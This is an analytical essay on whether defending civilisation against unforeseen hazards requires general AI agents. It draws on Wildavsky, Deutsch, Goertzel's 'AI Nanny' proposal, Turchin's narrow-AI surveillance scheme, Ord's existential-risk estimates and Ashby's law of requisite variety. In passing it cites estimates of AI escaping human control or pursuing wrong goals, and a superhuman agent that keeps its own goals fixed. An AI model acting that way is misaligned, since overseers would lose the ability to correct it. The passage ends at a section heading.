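# Does defence against unforeseen hazards require general intelligence?

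## What does the argument claim, and where does it come from?

The argument from unforeseen hazards is about how a civilisation should protect itself against dangers that nobody has described in advance. It starts from the fact that specialised tools can miss dangers they weren't designed to detect. A laboratory test for influenza, for example, reliably detects the virus by matching short stretches of its genes. The same test gives a negative result for a patient with a new coronavirus, even when it is working properly, because the coronavirus lacks those stretches. Somebody has to notice that patients are ill with something else, work out what it is and design another test. People who make the argument think that an artificial intelligence (AI) able to take on problems of any kind will increasingly have to do this work, because future dangers will move too fast for people or be too hard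 for them.

A hazard is anything that can cause serious harm. An unforeseen hazard is a danger that nobody responsible for defence had described in advance, or a known danger that arrives in a form nobody had described. This definition excludes many famous disasters. Boin, Comfort and Demchak (2010) point out that Hurricane Katrina, which flooded New Orleans in 2005, was predicted, but the authorities and residents still could not cope with it. They contrast it with the Boxing Day tsunami of 2004, which came as a surprise. Better foresight would have done little for New Orleans, because people there lacked the means to act on the forecast they already had.

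For this argument, a hazard counts as unforeseen only if the defenders themselves, and not just their tools, had no description of it beforehand. This is stricter than Dietterich's usage in *Steps Toward Robust Artificial Intelligence*, where "unknown unknowns" are the aspects of the world that a system's models do not capture. A danger can be unknown to a machine in that sense but familiar to the engineer who runs it.

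A narrow system is built or trained for a bounded set of tasks and cannot take on a new kind of task unless someone changes it. *Applying Deutsch's concept of good explanations to artificial intelligence and neuroscience* (2020) gives the example of a game-playing program that was better than people with one character on one map but needed separate training for every other character and map. A general system, such as a person, can learn or work out how to do new kinds of task across many fields without anyone rebuilding it for each one. Generality comes in degrees, and a machine with roughly human breadth is usually called artificial general intelligence, or AGI.

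An agent chooses and carries out its own sequence of actions towards a goal, whereas other systems answer a question or perform one step on request. Generality and agency are separate properties. The game-playing program is an agent because it picks its own moves throughout the game, but it is very narrow. A chatbot that answers one question about tenancy law and the next about plumbing, and does nothing in between, is fairly general but hardly an agent. The influenza test is neither general nor an agent, and a doctor is both.

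### The argument in five steps

Written out in full, the argument runs like this:

1. Nobody can foresee some of the hazards that are able to cripple civilisation.
2. Narrow tools counter only the threats that their designers foresaw.
3. So a civilisation needs some general intelligence in its defences.
4. Human intelligence will be too slow or too weak to do that job.
5. So a civilisation needs general AI agents in its defences.

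The list contains two conclusions. The weak conclusion, at step 3, is that general intelligence has to be available somewhere, whether in people, machines or a mixture of the two. Someone can accept this without holding any view about AI. The strong conclusion, at step 5, is that general intelligence has to be in machines that act.

Short versions of the argument tend to leave out step 4, the claim that humans cannot handle unanticipated threats themselves. They go from the premises that narrow tools handle only anticipated threats (step 1) and that the future holds unanticipated ones (step 2) straight to the conclusion that humanity must build general AI (step 5). This seems valid partly because "general intelligence" now sounds like a kind of software. But the world already contains about eight billion people with general intelligence, and if they can handle such threats, they satisfy the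 weak conclusion without any new machine. Step 4 is the most contestable part of the argument, so it should be stated.

"Too slow" and "too weak" are also different complaints, and they call for different machines. If people are too weak, meaning that they could not work out how to stop some new hazard however long they took, a general AI that answered their questions would be enough, because people could carry out its advice. The argument supports machines that act on their own only if people are clever enough but too slow, so that the harm arrives before they have decided anything. Step 5 is about agents, so it depends on the complaint about speed or on some other reason why good advice would not be enough. The relevant measure of speed is response latency, the time from the first sign of a hazard to a working countermeasure in use. A faster thinker shortens only the part of that time spent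 thinking and deciding.

There is a smaller gap between steps 2 and 3. A defence can work without anyone understanding the danger. For example, a full granary helps in a famine whatever caused it. A defender of step 3 can answer that somebody still has to notice the famine and decide who gets the grain. That seems right, but it leaves open how much intelligence the decision takes. Ordinary administrators have often been intelligent enough to make it.

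### The case for general intelligence somewhere

The weak conclusion also has a history outside AI, which includes a letter about a nuclear accident. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania overheated and released radioactive gas. The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky had recently argued in an article that refusing all risks is the riskiest course, and the accident seemed to refute him. In *Trial Without Error*, a letter to *American Scientist* dated 1 April, Wildavsky (1979) replied that it did not. He argued that people learn by making errors and correcting them. The first models of any technology are unreliable, and experience removes the faults. A rule that forbids any trial without a guarantee against error therefore forbids everything new. It also leaves existing errors uncorrected, because there are fewer mistakes to learn from.

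This rested on a contrast between two strategies. Anticipation means finding out what could go wrong and preventing it. Resilience, in Wildavsky's definition, means responding to the unexpected "by overcoming difficulties after they occur". His case against relying on anticipation alone begins with the planner's two sources of information, experience and theory. Experience covers only dangers that have already appeared, while theory covers possible dangers, which are "endless compared to those that have actually manifested themselves". A society that tries to guard against every possible danger spends so much that small organisations cannot compete, innovation slows, and responsibility for safety collects in a few large bodies.

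Wildavsky thought that such a society would have fewer ordinary accidents, but that any hazard that got past its precautions would be more likely to end in catastrophe. He gave two reasons: a few large organisations would all make the same response, which was "likely to be as wrong as it is late", and the society would already have spent on prevention the resources it needed for recovery. This is a direct argument for step 1, that some serious hazards will escape foresight. It also adds a point missing from the five steps, that a costly effort to foresee everything can make the remaining surprises worse.

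He still saw a use for anticipation, and wrote that the choice is about the balance between it and resilience. Relying entirely on resilience would overload a society's capacity to respond, while perfect anticipation would make resilience unnecessary. For energy policy, he proposed guarding against only the most likely and the most dangerous hazards, and keeping a variety of power sources so that if one failed, the others could cover for it. He favoured developing solar power, but noted that a change in climate or a sudden need for continuous high output might make it inadequate. He would also have limited nuclear power if it had seemed likely to dominate the industry.

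Wildavsky developed the contrast in his book *Searching for Safety* (1988) and gave a rule for balancing anticipation and resilience. As Short (1990) reports it in *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise*, the rule is that anticipation is the better strategy when people can predict the change well and know what to do about it. When either condition is missing, Wildavsky preferred more resilience and less anticipation, because a confident precaution may do more harm than good. He also argued that a whole system stays stable only if its parts keep facing risks, because the mechanisms for coping with surprise fall out of use unless people sample the unknown in small doses.

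*Risk and Safety*, a later encyclopedia article published under his name and Adam Wildavsky's, gives the clearest account of what a society should stock up on. Wildavsky and Wildavsky argue that anticipation works only for people who know what the harm will be, how probable it is and whether an effective remedy exists, and they judge that demand "often impossibly" large. Resilience requires much less prediction but much more accumulation of "generalizable resources", such as organisational capacity, knowledge, wealth, energy and communication, which people can use on problems they did not know would occur. Such a stock can be called general capacity, because it is not tied to a particular threat and can serve against any.

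So Wildavsky fully supports step 1 but only partly supports the weak conclusion at step 3, because intelligence is just one ingredient of general capacity and cannot replace missing energy or money. None of these writings discusses AI or implies that people will be too slow or too weak, so they don't support the strong conclusion.

Short doubted even Wildavsky's case for resilience. Many hazards that look new are old ones that scientists have only now discovered through careful monitoring, and governments funded much of that monitoring in order to anticipate hazards, the approach Wildavsky distrusted. Trial and error also teaches less when nobody has the theory to interpret the errors. Spare parts and backup systems protect only if they fail independently, and in large, tightly connected systems they often do not. These are fair points, and they somewhat strengthen the case for anticipation.

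A harder difficulty is scale. Wildavsky mocked excessive caution by comparing it to a line from a 1930s gangster film, in which a man is told that his first mistake will be his last. The comparison exaggerates the danger of a reactor or a new drug, but it accurately describes a hazard that could kill everyone, since bouncing back requires survivors. With dangers of that size, people have to learn after the first signs and before the full harm, so the question becomes whether they have enough time.

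Time is central to the physicist David Deutsch's version of the argument. In a talk at the TEDGlobal conference in Oxford, Deutsch (2005) began with the space between galaxies. He estimated that even there, a cube the size of the solar system contains about a million tons of matter, mostly hydrogen. With the right knowledge, a colony could turn the hydrogen into other elements, draw energy from the process, build a space station and do science. If people could live and learn even in such a place, he argued, then what limits them anywhere is knowledge, not resources. Civilisation is therefore vulnerable, because people will not survive a new danger without the particular knowledge it calls for. The astronomer Martin Rees had put civilisation's chance of lasting the century at one half. Deutsch doubted that probability was the right way to think about survival, which he said depends "on whether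 we create the relevant knowledge in time".

He then applied this to precaution. Prevention is better than cure when people know what to prevent, but no precaution can avoid a problem that nobody yet foresees, so he called for "a stance of problem-fixing not just problem avoidance". His example was global warming, which he thought was unavoidable before anyone knew of it. He wanted far more work on ways to lower the temperature or live with a higher one. His brief history of climate science is contestable, but the principle does not depend on it.

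Taken literally, the principle is too strong, since the full granary is a precaution that works against famines nobody foresaw. It is hard to fault as a claim about precautions aimed at one particular danger. The claim that knowledge is the limiting factor is more doubtful. The example of the cube shows, at most, that knowledge would be enough for people with unlimited time to build things. In an epidemic they have months, and part of any delay comes from factories, trials and transport after somebody has found the answer. Deutsch's phrase "in time" covers both finding the answer and building what it requires, but his argument is about finding it. Wildavsky and Wildavsky list wealth and energy alongside knowledge, and theirs is the safer account for emergencies.

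Deutsch generalised the point in his book *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). In chapter 9 he says that insufficient knowledge causes all evils. When people try to improve things and fail, he writes, the reason is always that they "did not know enough, in time" (passage reproduced in *The Principle of Optimism*). When the journalist John Horgan asked him about war, he repeated the claim and added that only the laws of physics can put an insuperable obstacle in the way of new knowledge (Horgan, *The Infinite Optimism of Physicist David Deutsch*). He calls the opposite attitude, avoiding everything not known to be safe, blind pessimism. In the central sentence of chapter 17, which Kagach quotes in *The Beginning of Infinity Handbook*, he asks people to judge institutions, plans and ways of life by how well they correct mistakes, which includes recovering from disasters.

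Deutsch therefore supports step 1, and he supports the weak conclusion more fully than Wildavsky does, because he makes survival depend on creating new explanations. He never mentions AI in the talk, and the knowledge-creating system he celebrates there is the human brain. In *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, Deutsch (2019) does favour AGI and wants it to be free to form its own conjectures, a proposal that several other contributors to the same volume would consider dangerous, according to the editor's introduction. But he can favour AGI without thinking that defence requires it. He also holds that people and AGIs have the same range of thought, so his philosophy does not support the half of step 4 which holds that people are too weak, though it leaves open whether they are too slow.

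### The case for a machine

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel gave an explicit version of step 4 in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011). He proposed an AGI that would temporarily protect humanity from destructive uses of its own technology, including AI, nanotechnology and synthetic biology. The nanny would also delay the Singularity until people understood how to bring it about safely. The Singularity is the supposed point at which machine intelligence far exceeds human intelligence and the outcome becomes impossible to predict. Goertzel published the idea for academic readers as *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity* (2012).

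The design is for a general intelligence that is also a full agent, since it would hold explicit goals and choose the actions it calculated would best achieve them. Goertzel describes the system as "somewhat above the human level", but also suggests that it might be as far above humans as humans are above apes. It would have worldwide surveillance and a large force of robots. Its goals would include preventing technologies that threatened its work, avoiding actions that a strong majority of people would oppose, leaving its own goals unchanged, and handing over power to a more intelligent AI within 200 years.

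Goertzel listed his premises, so they are easy to compare with the five steps. He argues that nobody can practicably halt the advance of technology, and that as it advances, individuals and small groups can do more damage with less money and less intelligence. People will become less able to monitor technology worldwide and prevent the most dangerous events. In his view, a nanny is also much easier to build than an AI that would reliably produce a good Singularity, and a permanent ban on new technology is undesirable. The premise about monitoring and prevention is step 4, which Goertzel states openly and gives a reason for.

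Goertzel offers only thin support for this premise, however. He says that recent trends strongly imply it, observes that government agencies are slow and unsophisticated, and asks the reader to imagine a few hundred brilliant, disaffected young scientists in league with terrorists. He admits that none of his factual premises is certain. The premise is also narrower than step 4, since it covers dangers that people create with technology but not natural ones.

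Goertzel's remedy also differs in kind from Wildavsky's. Wildavsky responded to the limits of foresight by preparing to recover, whereas Goertzel proposes a better forecaster, a single system that would spot dangerous inventions before anyone finished them. This would concentrate anticipation for the whole world in one body, an arrangement Wildavsky expected to fail rarely but catastrophically. Goertzel himself asks what would happen if, shortly after the launch, somebody saw a fatal flaw that nobody sees now and could no longer undo the mistake, but his whole reply is "Oops."

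According to LessWrong's *Nanny AI*, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon also objected that a safe nanny would require solving most, if not all, of the problems of Friendly AI, meaning an AI that keeps humane goals however much it improves itself. If so, the nanny saves little work. Goertzel replied that goals are far harder to preserve in a system that rewrites itself than in one designed not to. A more important problem for the five steps is that Goertzel offers no argument for step 2, though he gives a reason for step 4 and embraces step 5. He goes from the weakness of human monitoring to a superhuman general agent without asking whether humans could do the monitoring with a narrow system. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has also suggested that a superintelligence could reduce other existential risks (risks of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects), but this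 doesn't show that nothing else could.

Alexey Turchin, who writes on global risks, starts from that omission in *Narrow AI Nanny*. He objects that Goertzel's nanny is still superintelligent, so building it brings back every control problem it was supposed to postpone. He proposes instead an "AI Police", a worldwide surveillance system that runs on narrow AI and gets its power from enormous quantities of data rather than from "its wit". His historical model is the machine Alan Turing designed to break the German Enigma cipher, which did only that one job but gave the Allies an information advantage over the whole enemy war effort.

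Under the plan, the intelligence service of a nuclear superpower would first use narrow AI to gain a decisive advantage over every rival, then use that advantage to watch for and stop dangerous AI research, terrorism and most other existential risks. Turchin calls this "dangerous but realistic". He estimates that the advantage might last no more than a year and that trying to use it could start a world war.

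Turchin accepts that people need help. He thinks that only AI-powered control of the world may be enough to prevent biological catastrophes, which is a form of step 4. But he denies that the help requires general intelligence, so he rejects the inference to step 5. His reply has force against Goertzel, because Goertzel can already name most of the dangers he wants policed, and a narrow system can in principle look for named dangers.

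It has much less force against step 1. An AI Police could search for signs of illicit AI research or work on a pathogen because somebody had first decided to look for them. Turchin concedes that a world government without more advanced AI might fail to foresee future global risks, and he doubts that anyone could build a perfect model of the world without AGI. His scheme does show that general intelligence need not reside in the machine. The system he describes belongs to an intelligence agency, whose officers would have to recognise any danger it had not been set to search for.

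## How much danger comes from hazards nobody has foreseen?

Step 1 of the argument is only that some hazards able to cripple civilisation will go unforeseen. These could account for a small part of the total danger or most of it. If nearly every serious danger were already listed, Turchin's intelligence agency would have little to add. The share matters because money spent preparing for unknown hazards can't be spent on preventing nuclear war or the next influenza pandemic.

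Unforeseen hazards fall into three classes. Some are natural, such as a kind of stellar explosion that astronomers have yet to discover. Others are products of technology, including technology that nobody has invented yet. The rest are familiar hazards in an unfamiliar form, such as a well-known virus with a new and deadlier mutation. There is surprisingly good evidence about natural hazards but poor evidence about the other two classes, and the danger from some unforeseen hazards is nearly impossible to quantify.

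### Natural hazards

People discovered gamma-ray bursts, a natural hazard, by accident. During the Cold War, American satellites built to detect nuclear tests kept registering flashes that turned out to come from other galaxies. The philosopher Toby Ord told this story in *#72*, an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020). He said that people had found many of the known threats to humanity only in the last hundred years, and that he saw no particular sign of such discoveries coming to an end.

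Even so, we can put an upper limit on the risk of extinction from all natural hazards combined, including undiscovered ones. Humans have survived these hazards throughout the history of the species, and *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) uses this fact to calculate a limit. Let m be the chance that natural causes of every kind wipe out humanity in a given year, and assume that m stays constant. The chance of surviving one year is 1 − m, so the chance of surviving T years is (1 − m)^T, which is very nearly exp(−mT) when m is small.

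Fossils show that anatomically modern humans have existed for about 200,000 years. If m were 1 in 14,000, mT would be about 14.3, and the chance of lasting that long would be under one in a million. If m were 1 in 87,000, mT would be about 2.3 and the chance would be about one in ten. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues therefore regard an annual risk above 1 in 14,000 as almost certainly too high, and one above 1 in 87,000 as probably too high. A longer record of survival gives a tighter bound:

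| Start of the record | Length in years | Annual risk that gives a one-in-a-million chance of surviving so long | Annual risk that gives a one-in-ten chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modern humans, Ethiopian fossils | 200,000 | 1 in 14,000 | 1 in 87,000 |
| Modern humans, Moroccan fossil | 315,000 | 1 in 23,000 | 1 in 137,000 |
| The genus *Homo* | 2 million | 1 in 140,000 | 1 in 870,000 |

If the annual extinction risk were 1 in 87,000, humans would have had a one-in-ten chance of surviving this long. That is different from the probability that the risk is that high, which also depends on how plausible such a risk seemed before anyone looked at the fossils. But anyone who proposes a rate that would have given humans a one-in-a-million chance of surviving this long needs very strong independent evidence for it. Over a century, an annual risk of 1 in 87,000 comes to about 1 in 870, and the figure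 for the whole genus comes to about 1 in 8,700.

The obvious objection is survivorship bias, because only survivors can do this calculation. If natural disasters had wiped out intelligent life on nearly every planet where it arose, the few remaining observers would still look back on a long record of survival and might wrongly conclude that they were safe.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues reply with a model in which early humans must pass a further step, such as the development of language or science, before anyone can study the record. If extinction rates were very high, most species that reached this step would have reached it early, so their scientists would look back on a short history. For example, if extinction typically comes after 1,000 years and science after a million, the species that develop science will on average have taken only about 1,000 years. A record of 200,000 years is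 therefore still evidence of a low rate. When the step has a constant chance of happening each year, the bias can at most weaken the bound of 1 in 87,000 to about 1 in 53,000, and the bound of 1 in 14,000 to about 1 in 12,000.

The reply fails if science always takes about 200,000 years to appear, because every observer would then see a long record of survival whatever the risk had been. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find such a timetable implausible, since art and advanced tools had appeared in parts of Africa by 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before modern behaviour became widespread in Europe. They also compare the bound with evidence that does not depend on human survival. The highest estimates they cite are a yearly extinction risk of about 1 in 550,000 for a typical mammal species and about 18 mass extinctions in 541 million years. Both rates are well below the bound. Ord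 told Wiblin and colleagues that some theories about how to reason from one's own existence might still pose problems for his conclusions. The comparison with other mammals seems to me the best reason not to worry much about this, because those species could have died out and left humans alive to record it.

The bound covers only extinction, while step 1 is about hazards that could cripple civilisation. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite one estimate that very large volcanic eruptions occur about every 17,000 years, or about a 1 in 170 chance per century. The worst eruption of the last two million years happened 74,000 years ago, and archaeologists have found that communities in South Africa thrived before and after it. Those people did not depend on a power grid or on grain from another continent. A natural event that hunter-gatherers survived could do far more damage to a society that depends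 on both, so the fossil record allows for some severe natural surprises short of extinction.

### Products of technology

The same formula shows why the record puts no bound on the risk from new technology. For a machine switched on tomorrow, T is zero and exp(−mT) equals one whatever m is, so a high risk fits the record as well as a low one. A few decades of experience still leave the bound too high to be reassuring. With an annual extinction risk of 1 in 35, humanity would still have had a one-in-ten chance of surviving the 81 years since the first nuclear explosion.

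Without a long record, writers on the subject have had to rely on judgement. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) lists ways in which intelligent life from Earth might end suddenly, roughly in order of probability. The seventh entry is "Something unforeseen", below an engineered pathogen and above natural disease and asteroids. Bostrom argues that it would be foolish to feel sure that people had already imagined every significant risk, since future science may well reveal new ways of destroying the world. He gives no number and offers the order only as a basis for discussion. Supernovae and supervolcanoes do not belong in this entry, because people have already thought of them.

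Bostrom makes a stronger case under the next entry, physics disasters. Before the first atomic test, some scientists worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and others have since speculated that particle accelerators could create something that destroys the planet. Bostrom accepts that current theory appears to rule these disasters out. He worries that, because physicists keep discovering strange phenomena, there may be more realistic dangers that nobody has thought of. The history of discovery supports him, though it also includes false alarms such as the fear about the atmosphere, which could not have caught fire.

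The blog post *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* reports that Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020) gave unforeseen human-made risks about a 1 in 30 chance of causing an existential catastrophe in the next 100 years. That is about a fifth of the total risk, which he put at 1 in 6. He also gave engineered pandemics 1 in 30, and gave AI that escapes human control or pursues the wrong goals about 1 in 10. A group of other human-made risks, including nanotechnology and lasting dystopias, got about 1 in 50, and nuclear war and climate change got about 1 in 1,000 each.

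In *The Precipice Revisited*, a talk from February 2024, Ord said that the risk from climate change had fallen and the risk from nuclear war had risen, while the risks from pandemics and AI had changed in many ways with no clear overall direction. He gave no new estimates because he had rounded the old ones, usually to the nearest factor of ten, and none had changed that much. He did not revisit the category of unforeseen risks.

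It is hard to say what the 1 in 30 estimate is based on. The AI estimate at least has separate parts that people can dispute. Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that he saw about a 50% chance that somebody would create something more intelligent than humanity this century, and then a 20% chance that humanity would lose control of its future as a result. A similar estimate for unforeseen technology would require figures for how often inventors produce a new means of destroying civilisation and how often such a means would destroy it.

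History is a partial guide to how often new dangers appear. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues observe that a century ago, an existential risk from nuclear weapons or climate change might have seemed extremely implausible. Experts close to an invention can also fail to foresee it. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi called a nuclear chain reaction a "remote possibility", and within four years he was in charge of the first reactor.

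There is much less evidence about how often a new danger would prove fatal. Wiblin remarked in the same interview that he would expect far more medium-sized disasters than happen, and Ord agreed that this is some evidence of how few people want to cause them. But Ord argued that we can learn very little from the past record if a hundred times as many people get the tools to do something terrible. On the other hand, *Extinction of the human species* points out that a catastrophe would have to kill nearly everyone across a wide range of environments and leave any survivors unable to sustain themselves or reproduce, and that people would also have to fail to learn about the threat and respond in time.

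Ord says that each estimate could easily be three times too high or too low. The blog post calls that margin surprisingly narrow and suggests that uncertainty about whole orders of magnitude may be appropriate. One commenter adds that nobody can check the accuracy of such beliefs, because there are too few events to compare them with. The 1 in 30 is best read as one careful person's view that unforeseen technology is among the larger risks, like engineered pandemics, rather than the tiny ones, like asteroids. That ranking is reasonable, but the number is too uncertain to rely on much.

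### Familiar hazards in unfamiliar forms

Nobody seems to have a separate estimate for known hazards that arrive in a form nobody had described, but examples are easy to find. Bostrom describes Australian researchers who modified mousepox to make a contraceptive for mice and accidentally created a virus that killed all the unvaccinated mice and half of the vaccinated ones. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues mention that a government might mistake a minor asteroid impact for a nuclear attack and retaliate. Mirror bacteria, hypothetical microbes built from mirror-image molecules, would be a new form of a known hazard, infectious disease.

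Modern travel can spread a natural disease much further than before, so the bound from humanity's survival record no longer strictly applies to it, but the record still gives a little information. Someone who claims that natural disease now has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing extinction each year must also claim that modern conditions have made it at least 14 times more dangerous, or 870 times on the tightest bound. Ord doubts the change has been that large. He told Wiblin and colleagues that travel has made people more vulnerable, while medicine and wider settlement have made them less so, and he put the risk of extinction from natural pandemics at about 1 in 10,000 over the century.

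The bigger difficulty is deciding what counts as foreseen. Ord's table has a line for AI, but *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* lists five quite different kinds of AI disaster, and it is unclear which of them the line includes. A danger can have a name years before anyone can describe it well enough to build a defence. Most of the risk in Ord's total is foreseen if a name is enough, but much less of it is if defenders need a description of the particular virus or failure.

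### What follows for preparation

Economists have a theory of how people choose when they know their list of possibilities is incomplete. It began with Kreps's *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"* (1979), which concerns people who choose a set of options now and pick one from it later. A town deciding what to stock in its warehouse faces such a choice. If it were certain to need medicine, stocking grain as well would add no value. If it strictly prefers stocking both to stocking either one alone, it is acting as if it does not know which it will need. Kreps proved that, under certain conditions, people with such preferences act as if they are uncertain about their own future tastes.

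Mathematically, the value of a set of options is the sum, over possible futures, of the value of the best option in the set for each future. Suppose medicine is worth 1 in an epidemic and 0 in a famine, and grain is the reverse. Either one alone is worth 1, and the two together are worth 2.

*Recent developments in modeling unforeseen contingencies* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 1998) explains how Kreps later applied this to unforeseen events. People cannot list such events, but they can know that their list has gaps, and they show it by how much they give up to keep their options open. The survey distinguishes failing to foresee an event from giving it zero probability. Someone who has considered an event and dismissed it sees no loss in ignoring it, whereas someone who has never thought of it may change her plans merely on hearing that it might or might not happen.

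*Decision-theoretic approaches to non-knowledge in economics* (2014) draws the natural conclusion that the more people are unaware of, the more they prefer flexibility. This is hard to establish in Kreps's original model because, as Dekel and colleagues show, quite different sets of imagined futures can produce exactly the same choices. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini's *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space* (2001) largely solved this problem by using a richer set of choices. Their model also allows for people who sometimes prefer to limit their own options, so flexibility is not always worth having.

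Karni and Vierø (2014), in *Awareness of Unawareness*, add "none of the above" to the possible outcomes and let the decision maker judge how likely it is and how good or bad it would be. In their model, a discovery can make the remaining ignorance seem smaller or larger. Mapping a new region left less of the Earth to explore, but discovering atoms raised questions that nobody had known to ask. If discovering a dangerous technology is more like discovering atoms than mapping a region, each new one is a reason to expect others. Vierø (2022), in *Lost in objective translation*, adds that people may expect different surprises from different actions, such as pleasant ones from AI in radiology and unpleasant ones from AI in warfare. A new kind of defence may also bring surprises of its own.

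These models explain why flexibility can be worth funding, but not how much to spend on it. An example with invented numbers shows how the answer depends on the share of danger that is foreseen. Suppose a government can spend its budget either on dedicated defences, which stop 90% of the danger from foreseen hazards and none of the rest, or on general capacity, which stops 40% of all danger. If a share f of the danger is foreseen, dedicated defences stop 0.9f of the total, which is more than general capacity stops only if f is above about 44%. Dedicated defences would stop 72% of the danger if 80% of it were foreseen, but only 27% if 30% were.

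On Ord's figures, about 80% of the risk comes from named hazards. This seems to favour dedicated defences, unless somewhat under half of that named risk would arrive in a form nobody has described. If dedicated defences stop only 60% of foreseen danger, two-thirds of the danger must be foreseen for them to be the better choice. A real government would split the money between dedicated and general defences, because the first million spent on tracking asteroids does more good than the hundredth. This is close to the balance Wildavsky recommended for energy policy.

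A fairly modest amount of unforeseen danger can justify considerable general capacity, but it doesn't follow that this capacity has to be general AI. The post on Ord's estimates suggests that people who accept his numbers should perhaps put more effort into broad research on priorities and better decision-making in institutions, which would help against many risks at once. Ord is enthusiastic about cleaner indoor air and about sequencing all the genetic material in a sample, because both can deal with a wide range of germs, including new ones. Air filters, like the full granary, are hazard-agnostic, meaning they work without anyone knowing which threat has come. To be the better choice, general AI would have to prevent more danger for the same money than these alternatives do, after subtracting whatever danger it adds.

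## Do narrow tools stop only the threats their designers had in mind?

Step 2 of the argument is that narrow tools counter only the threats their designers foresaw. This is true of the influenza test but false of the air filter, even though the filter is about as narrow as a machine can be, so we need to know how the two differ. Cybernetics, AI research and physics each offer a theoretical reason to think that narrow tools are typically like the influenza test.

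### The theory behind the premise

Cybernetics is the study of control in machines and living things. In the 1950s W. Ross Ashby, one of its founders, worked out how many different responses a controller needs if it is to keep something steady. He called the result the law of requisite variety, where "variety" means the number of different states or actions. Suppose a heater with two settings has to keep a room at 20°C, and the room is so badly built that its temperature always equals the outside temperature plus whatever the heater adds:

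| Temperature outside | Room if the heater adds 20° | Room if the heater adds 15° |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | **20°** | 15° |
| 5° | 25° | **20°** |
| 10° | 30° | 25° |
| 15° | 35° | 30° |

The heater can hold the room at 20° on the two colder days. On the milder days the closest it can get is 25° and 30°, and it would need two more settings to do better. In general, a controller with R responses to D possible disturbances cannot reduce the number of different outcomes below D/R. With two settings and four days, the minimum is two outcomes, which the heater could achieve by keeping the room at 20° on the colder days and 30° on the milder ones.

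*The Law of Requisite Variety*, an online explanation of Ashby's result, gives a fuller version that measures variety in logarithms:

V(E) ≥ V(D) − V(R) − K

E stands for the outcomes and K for buffering, which reduces variety without any active response. Insulating the walls would be buffering, because it makes the room less sensitive to the weather whatever the heater does.

The law supports step 2. Designers give a narrow tool a fixed set of responses, chosen for the disturbances on their list. A hazard that isn't on the list adds to D but not to R, so more bad outcomes get through.

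However, the law concerns the number of responses, not intelligence. A general AI controlling the same heater would fail on the same two days, and a long enough list of instructions would satisfy the law without any intelligence. The law also assumes that a single response never has the same result against two different disturbances, which is why no temperature appears twice in any column of the table. This is true of the badly built room but not of an air filter, which produces the same clean air whichever virus is in the room. Ashby recognised that the number of disturbances depends on how finely the observer can distinguish them. A virologist may count a thousand respiratory viruses, but they all reach a filter as small airborne particles.

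*The Status of Requisite Variety* (Dewhurst, 1991) calls Ashby's principle "a limited tautology" and warns that people who treat it as a general truth may miss options when they design controllers. Here, someone who took the principle to mean that every new hazard needs a new response might never think of insulating the walls.

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet distinguishes two kinds of generalization. System-centric generalization is a learning system's ability to handle situations it has not met before. Developer-aware generalization is the ability to handle situations that neither the system nor its developer has met. If an engineer studies a sample of images and writes fixed rules for sorting them, the rules' error rate on images outside that sample measures developer-aware generalization.

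A developer's knowledge can make a system look more adaptable than it is. A chess program may play brilliantly because researchers thought hard about chess, and Chollet argues that people who call the program intelligent are confusing the researchers' intelligence with the program it produced. He says scores on a fixed task are a good measure only if that task is all anyone wants done. They are a poor guide to how a system will cope with situations its creator did not plan for.

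That is a careful statement of the worry behind step 2, but Chollet's grades of generalization also show where step 2 goes too far. The lowest grade is no generalization, as in a program that plays tic-tac-toe by running through every possible position. The next, local generalization, covers new examples of a familiar kind. A program trained to tell cats from dogs can sort new photographs, and a narrow tool can likewise stop a new threat that closely resembles an old one. Broad generalization covers a whole category of related tasks, including situations that the creators could not have foreseen. Chollet's example is a car that can drive itself anywhere. Such a car would still be a narrow system, because it only drives, yet it would cope with events on the road that its designers never imagined. Only the highest grade, extreme generalization to entirely new kinds of task, requires a general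 system.

Carlson and Doyle, in *Highly Optimized Tolerance*, make a more worrying claim, that preparing well for expected shocks can make a system more vulnerable to others. Their simple model of a forest is a 32 by 32 grid in which each site holds a tree or is empty. Sparks are much more likely in some places than in others, and when one hits a tree, the fire burns that tree and every tree connected to it through neighbouring sites. The yield is the share of the grid that still has trees after an average spark.

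If a forester plants at random, the yield falls sharply beyond a certain density, because most of the trees join into one cluster. Carlson and Doyle instead had a computer add trees one at a time, always at the site that would raise the expected yield most. The resulting forest had a yield above 90%. Its empty sites formed firebreaks, which were closer together where sparks were more common.

Tailoring a defence to expected threats can make it worse against others, as an invented example shows. Suppose a forest has 100 trees, and 98% of sparks land among the 20 trees in the west. The owner has enough firebreaks to divide the forest into 11 blocks, and a fire burns the whole block where it starts. She makes ten blocks of two trees in the west and leaves the other 80 trees as a single block. The average fire then burns 0.98 × 2 + 0.02 × 80, or about 3.6 trees, compared with about 9 if the blocks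 were equal. But if sparks start landing evenly across the forest, her average loss rises to 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 80, or about 64 trees, while equal blocks would still lose about 9.

Carlson and Doyle report the same pattern in their model. When sparks fall evenly on a forest designed for an uneven pattern, large fires become more common than small ones. The design is also very sensitive to mistakes, since one misplaced tree in a firebreak lets the fire through. They stress that the model does not realistically represent any particular system, but they see similar behaviour in computer networks, which can survive losing a router but are extremely sensitive to software bugs.

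If this carries over to civilisation's defences, a narrow tool could leave people worse off against a surprise than a cruder one would. But the fragility comes from close tuning rather than narrowness, since a forest with equal blocks is just as narrow and far less fragile. Carlson and Doyle note that engineers commonly settle for less than the maximum yield. *Optimal design, robustness, and risk aversion* reaches a similar conclusion through a mathematical analysis of the forest model, which shows that designs that avoid total ruin are more robust than highly optimised ones. Neither remedy needs anything intelligent to be present when the fire starts.

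### The failure of the COVID-19 models

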